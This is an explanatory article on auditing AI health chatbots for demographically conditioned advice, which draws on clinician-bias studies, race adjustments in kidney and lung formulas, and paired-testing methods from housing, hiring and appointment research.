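# Detecting demographically conditioned behavior in long advisory conversations with AI

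## What the question is and what counts as a biased difference

Demographically conditioned behavior is any systematic change in what an AI model says or does because of the user's demographic group, such as race, sex, age band or social class. The model may have been given the group as a label or inferred it. Researchers look for this behavior by changing the signs of a person's group, holding the rest of the case fixed, and comparing what the model does. That is fairly simple when the test is one question and one answer. It is harder in a long advisory conversation, where a person describes a problem, answers the model's questions, asks more and sometimes argues, because the group can affect the exchange at many points before the model gives its final advice.

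Many of these conversations concern health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* puts the January 2026 figure at 230 million. The count is the company's own and includes people planning a healthier routine as well as people with chest pain. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, looks more closely at the kind of advice where a difference could do harm. A quarter said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Across all eight health purposes in the survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one. That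 share was 29% among White adults, 35% among Black adults and 39% among Hispanic adults, and it was 28% among people with lower incomes and 48% among those with upper incomes.

### Two users with the same chest pain

Suppose two 54-year-old men each open a chat with the same model. Both have felt pressure in the chest for two days, which comes on when they climb stairs and eases when they sit down. Each man's father died of a heart attack at 58, and each stopped taking his blood pressure tablets a month ago, but neither will mention either fact unless the model asks. User A writes in African American English, and User B writes in the standard English used in newspapers. Neither states his race. Each conversation lasts eight turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

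The easiest things to compare are the final advice and its urgency. The model might tell User B to go to an emergency department now and User A to book an appointment this week. A tester who read only the last message would catch that difference.

But suppose User B gets a question about his family in the second turn, while User A gets one about stress at work. Both men's fathers are dead, and by the fifth turn only User B has mentioned it. The milder advice to User A may then be sensible given what he has said, and the unfairness lies in the second turn, when he wasn't asked about his family. A tester who gave the model all the facts at the start would miss this.

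Other differences are harder to notice. The model might mention a cardiologist and an exercise test to one man and only a walk-in clinic to the other. It might explain to one how narrowed arteries cause pain on exertion, but only tell the other what to do. Its tone might be warmer or more suspicious with one of them. If both men object in the seventh turn that it is probably heartburn, the model might repeat its warning to User B and give way to User A, so that two conversations that had matched until then end with different advice.

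A conversation's trajectory is its whole course, including which questions the model asked and which facts came out. A cue is anything that signals a group to the model. In this example the cue is dialect, but a stated label, a name, an earlier chat or a stored memory can also be a cue.

No two real patients differ only in dialect, so researchers write matched vignettes, which are copies of one case that are identical except for the person's demographic cue. They give each copy to the model, compare the answers, and often report a flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the model's answer changes.

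### Change, direction and justification

People who say that a model "is biased" may mean that its output changes with the group, that the change favors one group over another, or that nothing about the patients justifies the change. These claims need different evidence, and a study can establish one without establishing the others.

A little arithmetic separates change from direction. Take N matched pairs and a yes-or-no outcome, say whether the model sends the patient to an emergency department. Let a be the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy gets a yes, and b the number in which only the second group's copy does. Then:

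flip rate = (a + b) / N

directional difference = (a − b) / N

If 8 of 100 pairs flip in one direction (a = 8) and 7 flip in the other (b = 7), the flip rate is 15% and the directional difference is one percentage point. With a = 14 and b = 1, the flip rate is still 15%, but the directional difference is 13 points. The flip rate can therefore be the same for an erratic model and for one that tells one group to go home more often than the other.

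A flip rate alone does not show that the group caused the flips. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 vignettes from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. These figures suggest that the model reacts to edits in general, so the 14.9% is not evidence of sensitivity to gender in particular.

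A bias can also have a clear direction but cause hardly any flips. The same researchers gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, multiplying the odds by roughly 0.6. But it flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. Judged by flips alone, the model would have seemed practically unbiased, because it usually favored one answer too strongly for a shift of this size to change its choice.

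The direction of a difference is averaged over cases, so opposite differences can cancel out. A model might be more urgent with women than with men who report abdominal pain, less urgent with women who report chest pain, and show no difference overall. Even when there is an overall difference, we can't tell who is worse off without knowing what the right advice was. An extra trip to the emergency department can save a life, or it can leave a frightened person with a lost night and a large bill for nothing.

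That is a question about justification, and counting flips can't answer it. Yang and colleagues say their method tests whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. Much of the older literature is less careful. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and defined demographic bias as systematic variation in outputs based on characteristics such as gender, race or age. They report that 22 of the studies found bias, but this count needs some caution because their own summary table lists three studies with no discernible or significant bias, and they suspect that studies with null results often went unpublished. The definition matters more because it includes differences that may be justified. For example, the review lists as bias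 a finding that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people, who generally do need it more often. Without a clinical standard for the cases in question, the finding shows that these recommendations increased with age, but not whether any of them were wrong.

For User A, a biased difference is conditioned behavior that the patient's needs do not justify. It does not have to consistently favor one group over another. If User A's advice depends on his dialect, that is a fault in the model even if another user of the same dialect benefits. A consistent difference is worse because the losses then fall on one group.

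### When age, sex or race belongs in the answer

A user's age or sex is often a good reason for a model to answer differently. If User A had been 24, the model should have rated heart disease as less likely, as a doctor would. A model should ask a 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain about pregnancy, but not a man with the same symptom. Test designers allow for such differences. For example, MedPerturb, a set of 100 clinical vignettes that Yang and colleagues re-analyzed, excludes conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, for which changing the patient's sex should change the answer.

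Race has a worse record, and the standard example is the formula for kidney function. Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, using the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and facts about the patient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the history. The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the estimate by 21% for every Black patient, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, and in the United States a patient who is not yet on dialysis generally qualifies for transplant referral only when the estimate falls below 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got almost 22 under the first equation, and so would generally have had to wait for a referral.

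US transplant rules dropped the race adjustment in July 2022 and later required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of it. Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 patients at one Chicago center regained about 298 years in total, an average of 2.7 years each. Another 104 patients got no credit because the center could not find the old laboratory results it needed. The current equations still use age and sex but no longer use race (*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*).

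*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the 2009 equation was more even-handed than its 2021 replacement, because an estimate of, say, 75 corresponded to about the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. Under the 2021 equation, it argues, the same estimate corresponds to very different measured function in the two groups. If that is right, dropping race introduced an error of its own. This objection about accuracy deserves an answer, but it does not change what a US transplant center must now do.

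Lung testing went through a similar change with less loss of accuracy. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the result with those of healthy people of the same age, height and sex. Until recently, they also matched by race. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, the race-adjusted comparison may have led doctors to underestimate chronic lung disease in Black patients. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing it with race-neutral equations, which classify more Black patients and fewer White patients as having abnormal lung function. Evidence cited in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* indicates that the new equations predict breathlessness, walking distance and death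 at least as well as the old ones, which removes the main reason for keeping race in the comparison.

These cases make models harder to audit because the standard for what justifies a difference changes over time. A chatbot that added 16% to a Black user's estimated kidney function would have followed ordinary practice in 2015, but today it would be using a withdrawn formula. An auditor has to specify the clinical standard and its date before looking at the answers.

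### When equal treatment is the mistake

A model that ignores groups altogether can still give some of them worse advice. For example, telling every user to watch for redness around a wound treats them equally, but it serves people with dark skin badly because redness is less visible on them. A good answer would also describe warmth, swelling and pain.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) points out that a model that disregards race can get a perfect score on many existing bias tests, so those tests cannot detect the harm of ignoring a difference that matters. The paper proposes measuring both difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should, and contextual awareness, its ability to do so only where it should. The two trade off against each other. The paper also finds that some methods for reducing bias, such as moral self-correction, can make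 a model worse at recognizing real differences.

How often equal treatment is the wrong answer depends on the test set. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a selection of this work's items on race and gender, of which 1,121 call for different treatment and 698 for equal treatment. A model that always chose equal treatment would be correct on about 38% of them. But these items concern occupations, law and affirmative action, and some of the answers depend on political judgment. One question in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) is whether there should be a conscious effort to raise the share of Black Americans, White Americans or neither among postsecondary teachers. People of good will disagree about that, but they have much less reason to disagree about what an infected wound looks like on dark skin, so in medicine it is in some ways easier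 to say when a difference is warranted.

Whether a difference counts as biased also depends on what the model is responding to. If User A says that he has no insurance, a model that tells him about a low-cost clinic is using a fact he supplied. If he has said nothing about money and the model leaves out the cardiologist because his dialect suggests that he is poor, it is relying on a guess about his group, even though the two replies might be word for word the same. In a conversation the model can nearly always ask him instead, so the guess is harder to excuse than it would be in a single reply.

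### Why a model might do this

One likely source of bias is the text models learn from. Human clinicians have not treated all groups alike, and their notes, textbooks and case reports reflect this. Omar and colleagues warn that models may reproduce biases because the human writing they train on often contains them. They cite a study of four older models, each of which at some point repeated a debunked racial stereotype about medicine. The race-adjusted kidney formula has been dropped, but decades of writing that presented it as correct still exist.

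The other source is adaptation to the user, which developers deliberately build in. OpenAI describes its health feature as a way to have more personalized conversations. With permission, it draws on a user's medical records, and it can save memories from one health conversation to use in later ones. Much of this is useful because a model that has a record of a kidney condition can warn against the wrong painkiller. But a model that detects User A's dialect to match his way of speaking could also use that information when judging how urgent his chest pain is.

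The two explanations imply somewhat different patterns. Bias from training text should appear as soon as the model reads a label such as "Black man, 54", even in a single prompt. Bias from adaptation may take time to appear, as the model gathers cues over several turns or from memory, so a test that ends after one reply could miss it.

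## What studies of human clinicians found

If models pick up bias from medical writing, differences in how clinicians have treated groups are a good guide to what a model might do. Researchers have studied clinicians mainly by giving them invented cases, comparing the records of real patients, and observing visits, sometimes with an actor playing the patient. The results don't always agree, partly because each method covers a different stage of a patient's care.

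### Invented cases

The best-known experiment is *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999). In it, 720 primary care doctors watched a filmed interview with a patient who had chest pain, then said whether they would refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, spoke the same scripts and made the same hand movements, and patients of the same age had the same job and insurance. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the risk factors and the result of a stress test, which made 144 versions of the case. Each doctor saw one version, chosen at random.

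The doctors referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. They also referred 90.6% of men and 84.7% of women. Schulman and colleagues summarized each gap as an odds ratio of 0.6, and the press took this to mean that a referral was 40% less likely. But the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so for race the sums are:

odds for White patients = 0.906 / 0.094 = 9.6

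odds for Black patients = 0.847 / 0.153 = 5.5

odds ratio = 5.5 / 9.6 = 0.57

ratio of probabilities = 0.847 / 0.906 = 0.93

Black patients were therefore about 7% less likely to get a referral, not 40%. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are close when an event is rare, but here about nine patients in ten got a referral.

Three doctors at Dartmouth, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, published this correction in the same journal five months later. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarizes it. The three also pointed out that the doctors in the study had referred 91% of White men, White women and Black men, but only 78% of Black women. Averaging Black women with Black men produced a gap by race, and averaging them with White women produced an equal gap by sex. According to California Healthline's *MINORITY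 HEALTH*, the original authors conceded that the odds ratio had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the overstatement.

A gap of 13 points for Black women is still large, but only two actresses played all the Black women, so something else about them could explain part of it. The result held when Schulman and colleagues adjusted for how the doctors rated each patient's personality, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Dartmouth doctors also objected that catheterization is not always the best care, so fewer referrals don't necessarily mean worse treatment.

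At an earlier step in the experiment, the difference ran the other way, with doctors ordering a stress test for 97.8% of Black patients and 93.3% of White patients. The doctors also judged the Black patients to be of lower social class, although the stated jobs and insurance were the same. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that White and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain, and traced this to beliefs about status and hardship rather than to race itself. If a model also infers class from race, a test that varies only race could be picking up the effect of those inferences.

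Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied false beliefs as a cause of poor pain treatment. They asked 222 White medical students and residents whether various statements about biological differences between Black and White people were true. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024) report in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* that 40% of first- and second-year students accepted that Black people have thicker skin. According to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, the half of participants who held such beliefs rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients' and recommended worse treatment for it. The other half rated Black patients' pain higher and showed no bias in treatment.

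Hoffman and colleagues measured beliefs rather than assigning them, so their study doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the worse treatment. It is still a reason to check a model for the false beliefs as well as for the worse treatment. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) has since examined both in language models.

There is less evidence that clinicians attribute one group's symptoms to psychological causes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a vignette study of low back pain in which female clinicians, but not male ones, rated antidepressants and mental-health referral higher for women than for men. The pattern is worth looking for in a model because the harm could be serious, as when the model asks User A about stress instead of about his father's heart.

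### Patient records

Records show how real patients were treated, but those patients differ in more than their demographic group. *Gender Disparity in Analgesic Treatment of Emergency Department Patients* (Chen, Shofer and colleagues, 2008) followed 981 adults who came to one city emergency department with recent abdominal pain. Women and men reported nearly the same pain, averaging 6.7 and 6.5 out of 10. Staff gave any painkiller to 60% of the women and 67% of the men, and an opioid to 45% of the women and 56% of the men. Among those who got a painkiller, women waited a median of 65 minutes and men 49.

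Some of this may be because the men and women had different illnesses. Kidney stones, which are notoriously painful, affected 45 of the 342 men but only 26 of the 639 women. When the researchers left out diagnoses that only one sex can have, the opioid gap narrowed from 11 points to 9. The gap was clear among patients under 50, but there was little sign of one among older patients. The doctor's sex made no noticeable difference.

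The adjustment for triage is harder to interpret. Triage nurses put about two-thirds of the men in the two most urgent classes, but just under half of the women. Before any adjustment, men were 1.24 times as likely as women to get an opioid. Among patients in the same triage class, they were 1.13 times as likely, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.28, so the remaining gap was uncertain. If the women really were less ill, the adjustment is right and explains nearly half of the gap. But if the nurses underrated the women's illness, it removes part of the bias the researchers were trying to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that triage was subjective and that they did not check the nurses' judgments.

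An auditor would make a similar mistake by comparing User A with User B only in conversations where both mentioned their fathers' heart attacks, because that excludes the conversations in which the model never asked User A.

Later studies of sex and pain relief have had mixed results. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* again found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for pain relief. *A Multicenter Evaluation of the Impact of Sex* found that women with abdominal pain were less likely than men to get a painkiller in the first 90 minutes, but there was no such gap for fractures. One plausible reason is that a fracture shows up on an X-ray, whereas a doctor often has to take a patient's word for abdominal pain. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency department studies have found no difference,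 or that women received more painkillers.

The evidence of undertreatment is more consistent for race. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* cites a meta-analysis covering fractures, back pain and other injuries, in which non-White patients were less likely than White patients to get any painkiller, and less likely to get an opioid. In its own data on abdominal pain, Black patients were less likely to get non-opioid painkillers too, which fear of opioid addiction can't easily explain. In Chen and colleagues' cohort, Black patients had lower odds of getting an opioid, but there was no clear difference in whether they got any painkiller.

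### Why invented cases and records can disagree

Schulman and colleagues found that doctors referred Black men for catheterization as often as White men. But among Medicare patients hospitalized with heart attacks in 1994 and 1995, doctors referred White patients 40% more often than Black patients, regardless of the doctor's race, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors’ Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care, NEJM Study Finds*.

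Both findings can be right, because a vignette usually tests one decision after someone has gathered the facts. In real care, a patient has to reach a hospital that offers the procedure, get someone to take the symptoms seriously, have the right tests and get the referral. Suppose that at each of these four steps a Black patient's chance of going on to the next is 5% lower than a White patient's. The chance of getting through all four is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, times as high, which is 19% lower. A vignette study of the referral alone, with a few hundred doctors, would probably miss the 5% difference at that step.

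Some evidence suggests differences at the earlier steps. *Unequal Relief* cites national US data from 2014 to 2018 showing that women who came to emergency departments with chest pain waited longer than men and were less likely to get an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A vignette that supplies the electrocardiogram can't detect these differences.

Medical records can show a gap that no clinician's bias caused, because patients differ in how ill they are, which hospitals they can reach and whether they want a procedure. Vignette studies may understate bias, because doctors might rely more on stereotypes when they are tired and in a hurry. The doctors in Schulman and colleagues' study answered at a computer in a conference hall, with no other patients waiting, and knew that someone was studying their decisions.

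### Observed and staged visits

Researchers study the conversation itself by recording visits and having trained raters score them. A common scheme is the Roter Interaction Analysis System, which covers qualities such as dominance, warmth, attentiveness and hurry. *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 91 primary care visits that raters had scored in three-minute slices, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6.

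Johnson and colleagues (2004) found that doctors were 23% more verbally dominant with Black patients than with White patients, meaning they talked more relative to the patient, and 33% less patient-centered. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?* reports these figures and cites evidence that doctors' notes more often cast doubt on what Black patients report. Cooper and colleagues (2012) measured doctors' bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair Black and White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Doctors whose scores showed a stronger pro-White bias dominated conversations with Black patients more, according to *Racial Implicit Bias and Communication Among Physicians in a Simulated Environment* (Gonzalez, Ark and colleagues, 2024). *Racial Disparities at the End of Life* reports that physicians tell Black patients near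 the end of life less about their diagnosis, prognosis and treatment.

Black patients with lung cancer ask fewer questions and make fewer requests for pain medication than White patients, and their doctors give them less information, as Shields, Griggs and colleagues (2019) note in *The Influence of Patient Race and Activation on Pain Management*. A recording of a real visit doesn't settle whether the doctors are responding to quieter patients or the patients are quiet because of how doctors treat them.

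Shields and colleagues dealt with this by controlling the patient's side of the visit. They sent trained actors unannounced to 96 doctors who had agreed to take part, much as testers pose as clients to check for discrimination in other services. Each actor played a 62-year-old man with advanced lung cancer whose medication no longer controlled his pain. Some actors asked questions, interrupted and made requests, and others accepted whatever the doctor said. The researchers secretly recorded the visits and analyzed 181 of them. The doctors spotted the actor in 15% of them, and leaving those visits out hardly changed the results.

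The doctors prescribed an opioid in 71% of visits, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of race on whether they prescribed one, on the dose or on how thoroughly they explored the pain. But this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the odds ratio for a Black patient getting an opioid was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.44, which is consistent with either a large gap or none. In a later analysis by specialty, cancer specialists were less likely to prescribe opioids to the Black actors, while primary care doctors showed no difference. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so a new study needs to test it. They suggest that race had little effect on the decision because doctors widely agree on using opioids for advanced cancer pain. Even so, only 38% of visits ended with an adequate dose, so many patients of both races would have stayed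 in pain.

The assertive actors got a more thorough pain assessment regardless of their race. If the test users from one group are more assertive than the others, an auditor could therefore mistake an effect of assertiveness for an effect of race.

Elliott and colleagues (2016) put 33 hospital doctors in realistic simulations with Black and White actors who played dying cancer patients and read from matching scripts. According to UPMC, the medical center affiliated with the University of Pittsburgh, the doctors said much the same things to both, but their nonverbal behavior scored 7% lower with the Black patients. They were more likely to stand at the bedside and touch the patient sympathetically when the patient was White. Their treatment decisions hardly differed. They admitted 14 of 32 Black patients and 12 of 32 White patients to intensive care, and put 5 Black patients and 4 White patients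 on a breathing tube. A study this small could easily miss a real difference in treatment, but it shows that manner can differ without an obvious difference in decisions, so the two need separate comparisons.

Findings on manner are also mixed. *Non-verbal communication between primary care physicians and older patients* analyzed visits by physician and patient race and found that White physicians behaved no differently toward Black and White patients, while Black physicians had more open posture and used more touch with Black patients. Because a chatbot has no body language, an auditor would have to look for coldness in its wording.

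Gonzalez and colleagues used a case similar to User A's. Their actors played a 52-year-old man with a dangerous heart condition and pain in the upper abdomen instead of the chest. Unless the doctor asked, he did not mention that the pain had been getting worse. Sixty doctors each saw one actor over video, and the actor then rated the doctor's communication. White actors' ratings rose by 1.31 points for each unit of pro-White bias on the bias test, while Black actors' ratings rose by only 0.02 points. Ratings of how doctors gathered information followed the same pattern.

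These ratings are hard to interpret because only three of the actors were Black, and they gave higher scores overall. A count of which doctors asked about the worsening pain would be more direct evidence. The case design is still useful for testing whether a model asks one group about it more often than another.

### Patterns to look for in a model's advice

These studies suggest five patterns to look for. The evidence is strongest for less treatment and thin for fewer questions and for psychological explanations. The last column marks the patterns that researchers can detect in human care only by observing the encounter. With a chatbot, they can look for these patterns in the full transcript.

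| Pattern | What to compare between matched users | Needs an observed encounter? |
|---|---|---|
| Less treatment | Urgency of the advice, and which tests, drugs and specialists the model mentions | No |
| Symptoms attributed to psychological causes | Whether the model suggests stress or anxiety before it has considered a physical cause | No |
| Fewer questions | Which risk factors and warning signs the model asks about, and how early | Yes |
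| Less information | Whether the model explains the likely cause, the options and the reasons for its advice | Yes |
| A colder manner | Sympathy, suspicion, and whether the model responds to the user's own worries | Yes |

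## Paired testing with human testers

The actors whom Shields and colleagues sent to doctors' offices worked much as housing testers do. Fair housing groups in the United States have used paired testing to investigate complaints since the 1960s. They send two people with the same needs and qualifications, but from different groups, to the same landlord or agent and compare their treatment. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has also used the method for research, and HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) lists four national studies, from 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The 2012 study is the most useful guide to auditing a conversation because its testers went through several stages with each agent and recorded each stage separately.

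### How a paired test works

For *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) drew homes at random from recent advertisements and sent two trained testers to ask about each one. One tester was White and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian. They were of the same sex and similar age, and both were assigned incomes that clearly qualified them for the home.

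One tester has to go first, and the order can matter. In one test, an agent showed the White tester a two-bedroom apartment and a one-bedroom apartment. The Hispanic tester arrived two hours later, and the agent said that nothing was available. This looks like discrimination, but both apartments could conceivably have been rented in those two hours. Researchers can randomize the order so that, over many tests, going second doesn't disadvantage one group more than the other.

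Each tester then fills in a form without consulting the other. In research, the form has fixed answers so that thousands of tests can be compared. It has separate entries for whether the agent agreed to meet, how many homes the agent mentioned and how many the tester saw, because a single overall rating would not show at which stage the agent treated the two testers differently.

Finally, the researchers compare the two forms within each pair. This removes the effect of the agent's general manner, because an agent who is unhelpful to everyone is unhelpful to both testers. A table in the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013) shows that in the 2012 rental tests, agents told the White tester about more homes than the Black tester in 27.5% of pairs, and told the Black tester about more in 18.5%. The flip rate was therefore 46%,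 but the directional difference was only 9 points.

Housing researchers call the 27.5% the gross measure and the 9 points the net measure. Turner and colleagues rely mainly on the net measure, because 25 years of analysis suggests that the gross measure includes a lot of chance variation. For example, an agent may have been busier in the afternoon. But the net measure can be too low if some agents favor minority testers. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* explains that the 2000 study measured chance directly by sending three testers, two of them of the same race, to some agents. Any difference in how an agent treated those two could not be due to race.

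### Tests that send only an application

A correspondence test replaces the testers with written applications. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans but which many people did not recognize as Black.

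Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. A White name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Of the employers, 8.4% favored the White applicants and about 3.5% favored the Black ones. The other 88% treated them equally, but mostly because they called nobody, so their equal treatment is little evidence of how fair they were. Similarly, if two users both get "see a doctor if it continues", their conversations may not have given the model much chance to treat them differently.

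Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the résumés in each group were alike on average. No researcher can guarantee that two people are alike. Résumés are also cheap enough to send by the thousand. But the test ends at the callback, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could not see who got the job, at what wage, or what the interviewer asked.

### What happened after the first contact

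The 2012 housing study covered more of the encounter. It included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 with renters and 3,209 with buyers. Testers first tried to make an appointment by telephone or email, then asked an agent in person what was available and asked to see it. The table gives the results for each minority group relative to its White partners. The last two columns combine all the stages, so they also reflect any failure to get an appointment.

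| Testers | Gap in getting an appointment | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black renters | No clear gap | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | No clear gap | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | No clear gap | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 2.4 points | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | No clear gap | 15.5% | 18.8% |

Hispanic buyers had no statistically significant disadvantage overall. For the other groups, a study that only measured whether buyers got an appointment would have found almost no disadvantage, but Asian buyers saw about one fewer home than their White partners for every two visits. No single buyer could have noticed this, because a pleasant agent who shows three homes gives no sign that a fourth was available.

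Agents may have treated testers equally at first contact partly because they couldn't yet tell the testers' race. Turner and colleagues had some coders guess each tester's race from the name and a voice recording, and others guess it with a photograph as well. Agents were more likely to refuse an appointment to Black and Asian renters whom the coders could identify by name and speech than to minority renters who seemed White. A model that has read only one short message from User A may likewise have too little information to discriminate by race.

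Agents can also treat testers differently by imposing an extra condition on one of them. One agent refused to meet a Black tester until the tester had talked to a lender, but made an appointment with her White counterpart without mentioning a lender. A form that recorded only refusals might not have shown why this agent refused.

In 1977, agents often told Black renters that an advertised home was unavailable when it was available to White renters. This had become much rarer by 1989, but the net gap in the number of homes shown to renters grew over the same years. Turner and colleagues suggest that the gap may have grown because agents were turning fewer Black renters away at the start. Someone who tracked only the number of homes shown would have thought that discrimination was getting worse.

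Even the 2012 tests stopped before the application stage, because testers can't legally submit false information in a rental or loan application. The study therefore could not show who got a lease or a mortgage. Every tester was also clearly qualified, which gave agents little excuse to hesitate. Turner and colleagues cite evidence that less clearly qualified testers meet more discrimination. Similarly, an audit that tests a model only on textbook heart attacks could miss discrimination that appears in less clear cases.

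### Calls to therapists and doctors

In health care, most paired tests examine whether testers can get an appointment. For *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, Kugelmass (2016) left recorded messages for 320 New York City psychotherapists in solo practice who belonged to one insurance network. Each therapist heard from a Black caller and a White caller, a month apart. The two callers had the same sex, social class, and insurance, and both mentioned depression or anxiety and asked for a weekday evening appointment.

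Therapists offered some appointment in response to 28% of calls from White middle-class callers, 17% from Black middle-class callers, and only 8% from working-class callers of either race. Among middle-class callers, the difference again came after the first response. Therapists returned Black and White callers' calls at about the same rate but offered the Black callers fewer appointments. Some of that gap is hard to interpret, because 31% of all returned messages said only something like "please call me back", and Kugelmass counted these as no offer.

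The casting also weakens the comparison between races. One actress voiced both White women and another voiced both Black women, and the men's parts were divided the same way. Using the same voice for both classes helps the class comparison, but the race comparison rests on four voices, one of which may have been more appealing. Kugelmass had listeners check that the recordings sounded authentic, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

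In *Are you accepting new patients?*, Leech, Irby‐Shasanmi and Mitchell (2018) tested the effects of name and accent separately. Their callers, all Black women, telephoned 205 children's and family doctors' offices in pairs, in random order and within 48 hours of each other. In some pairs, both callers sounded White, but one gave a Black-sounding name such as Keisha Jackson. In others, both gave White-sounding names, but one spoke with a Black accent. Staff answered the title question with a plain yes in 71% of calls with a Black cue and 76% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But a Black-sounding name seemed to make a yes less likely, while a Black accent seemed to make staff more likely to ask a question before answering. This was a pilot with few calls per cue, so the difference between the cues needs a larger test.

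Being asked more questions can go along with better treatment. In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* (Wisniewski and Walker, 2020), seven women called 804 doctors' offices in Texas as new patients and said they had no insurance only if asked. Schedulers asked 81% of Black callers, 63% of Hispanic callers and 39% of White callers about insurance, and offered appointments to 88%, 77% and 56%, respectively. Callers who were asked were much more likely to be offered an appointment, perhaps because schedulers were trying to avoid patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and were relieved to hear that these callers would pay for themselves.

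The Black and Hispanic callers got later dates than the White callers, by 3.7 and 2.6 days on average. But each office received only one completed call, so there were no matched pairs, and the Hispanic callers tended to ring more than an hour later in the day than the White callers. After Wisniewski and Walker adjusted for call time, neither gap was statistically significant at the 5% level. Paired calls at randomized times would have controlled for timing better than a statistical adjustment afterwards.

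### Objections to the method

In the early 1990s, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized tests that sent pairs of people to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan summarize part of the criticism. Researchers can match testers on height, clothes and hairstyle, but employers may respond to a trait nobody thought to match, such as confidence. Matching can even make this worse, because when two applicants are otherwise alike, a small remaining difference may decide who gets the job. Researchers could also afford only a few pairs of testers, so one badly matched pair could produce the whole result.

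Random assignment of names to résumés answers that objection, but Heckman and Siegelman had another that applies to résumés too. Suppose an employer calls an applicant when

q + u > c

where q is the quality shown on the résumé, c is the employer's bar, and u is everything else that affects the decision. Let u average zero for both groups and follow a normal distribution, but with a standard deviation of 1 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2. If the résumés are one unit below the bar, group 1 gets callbacks 15.9% of the time and group 2 only 9.1%. If they are one unit above it, the rates are 84.1% and 90.9%. The employer applies the same bar to everyone and rates the groups equally on average, yet the test shows a bias, and its direction depends on how good the researchers made the résumés.

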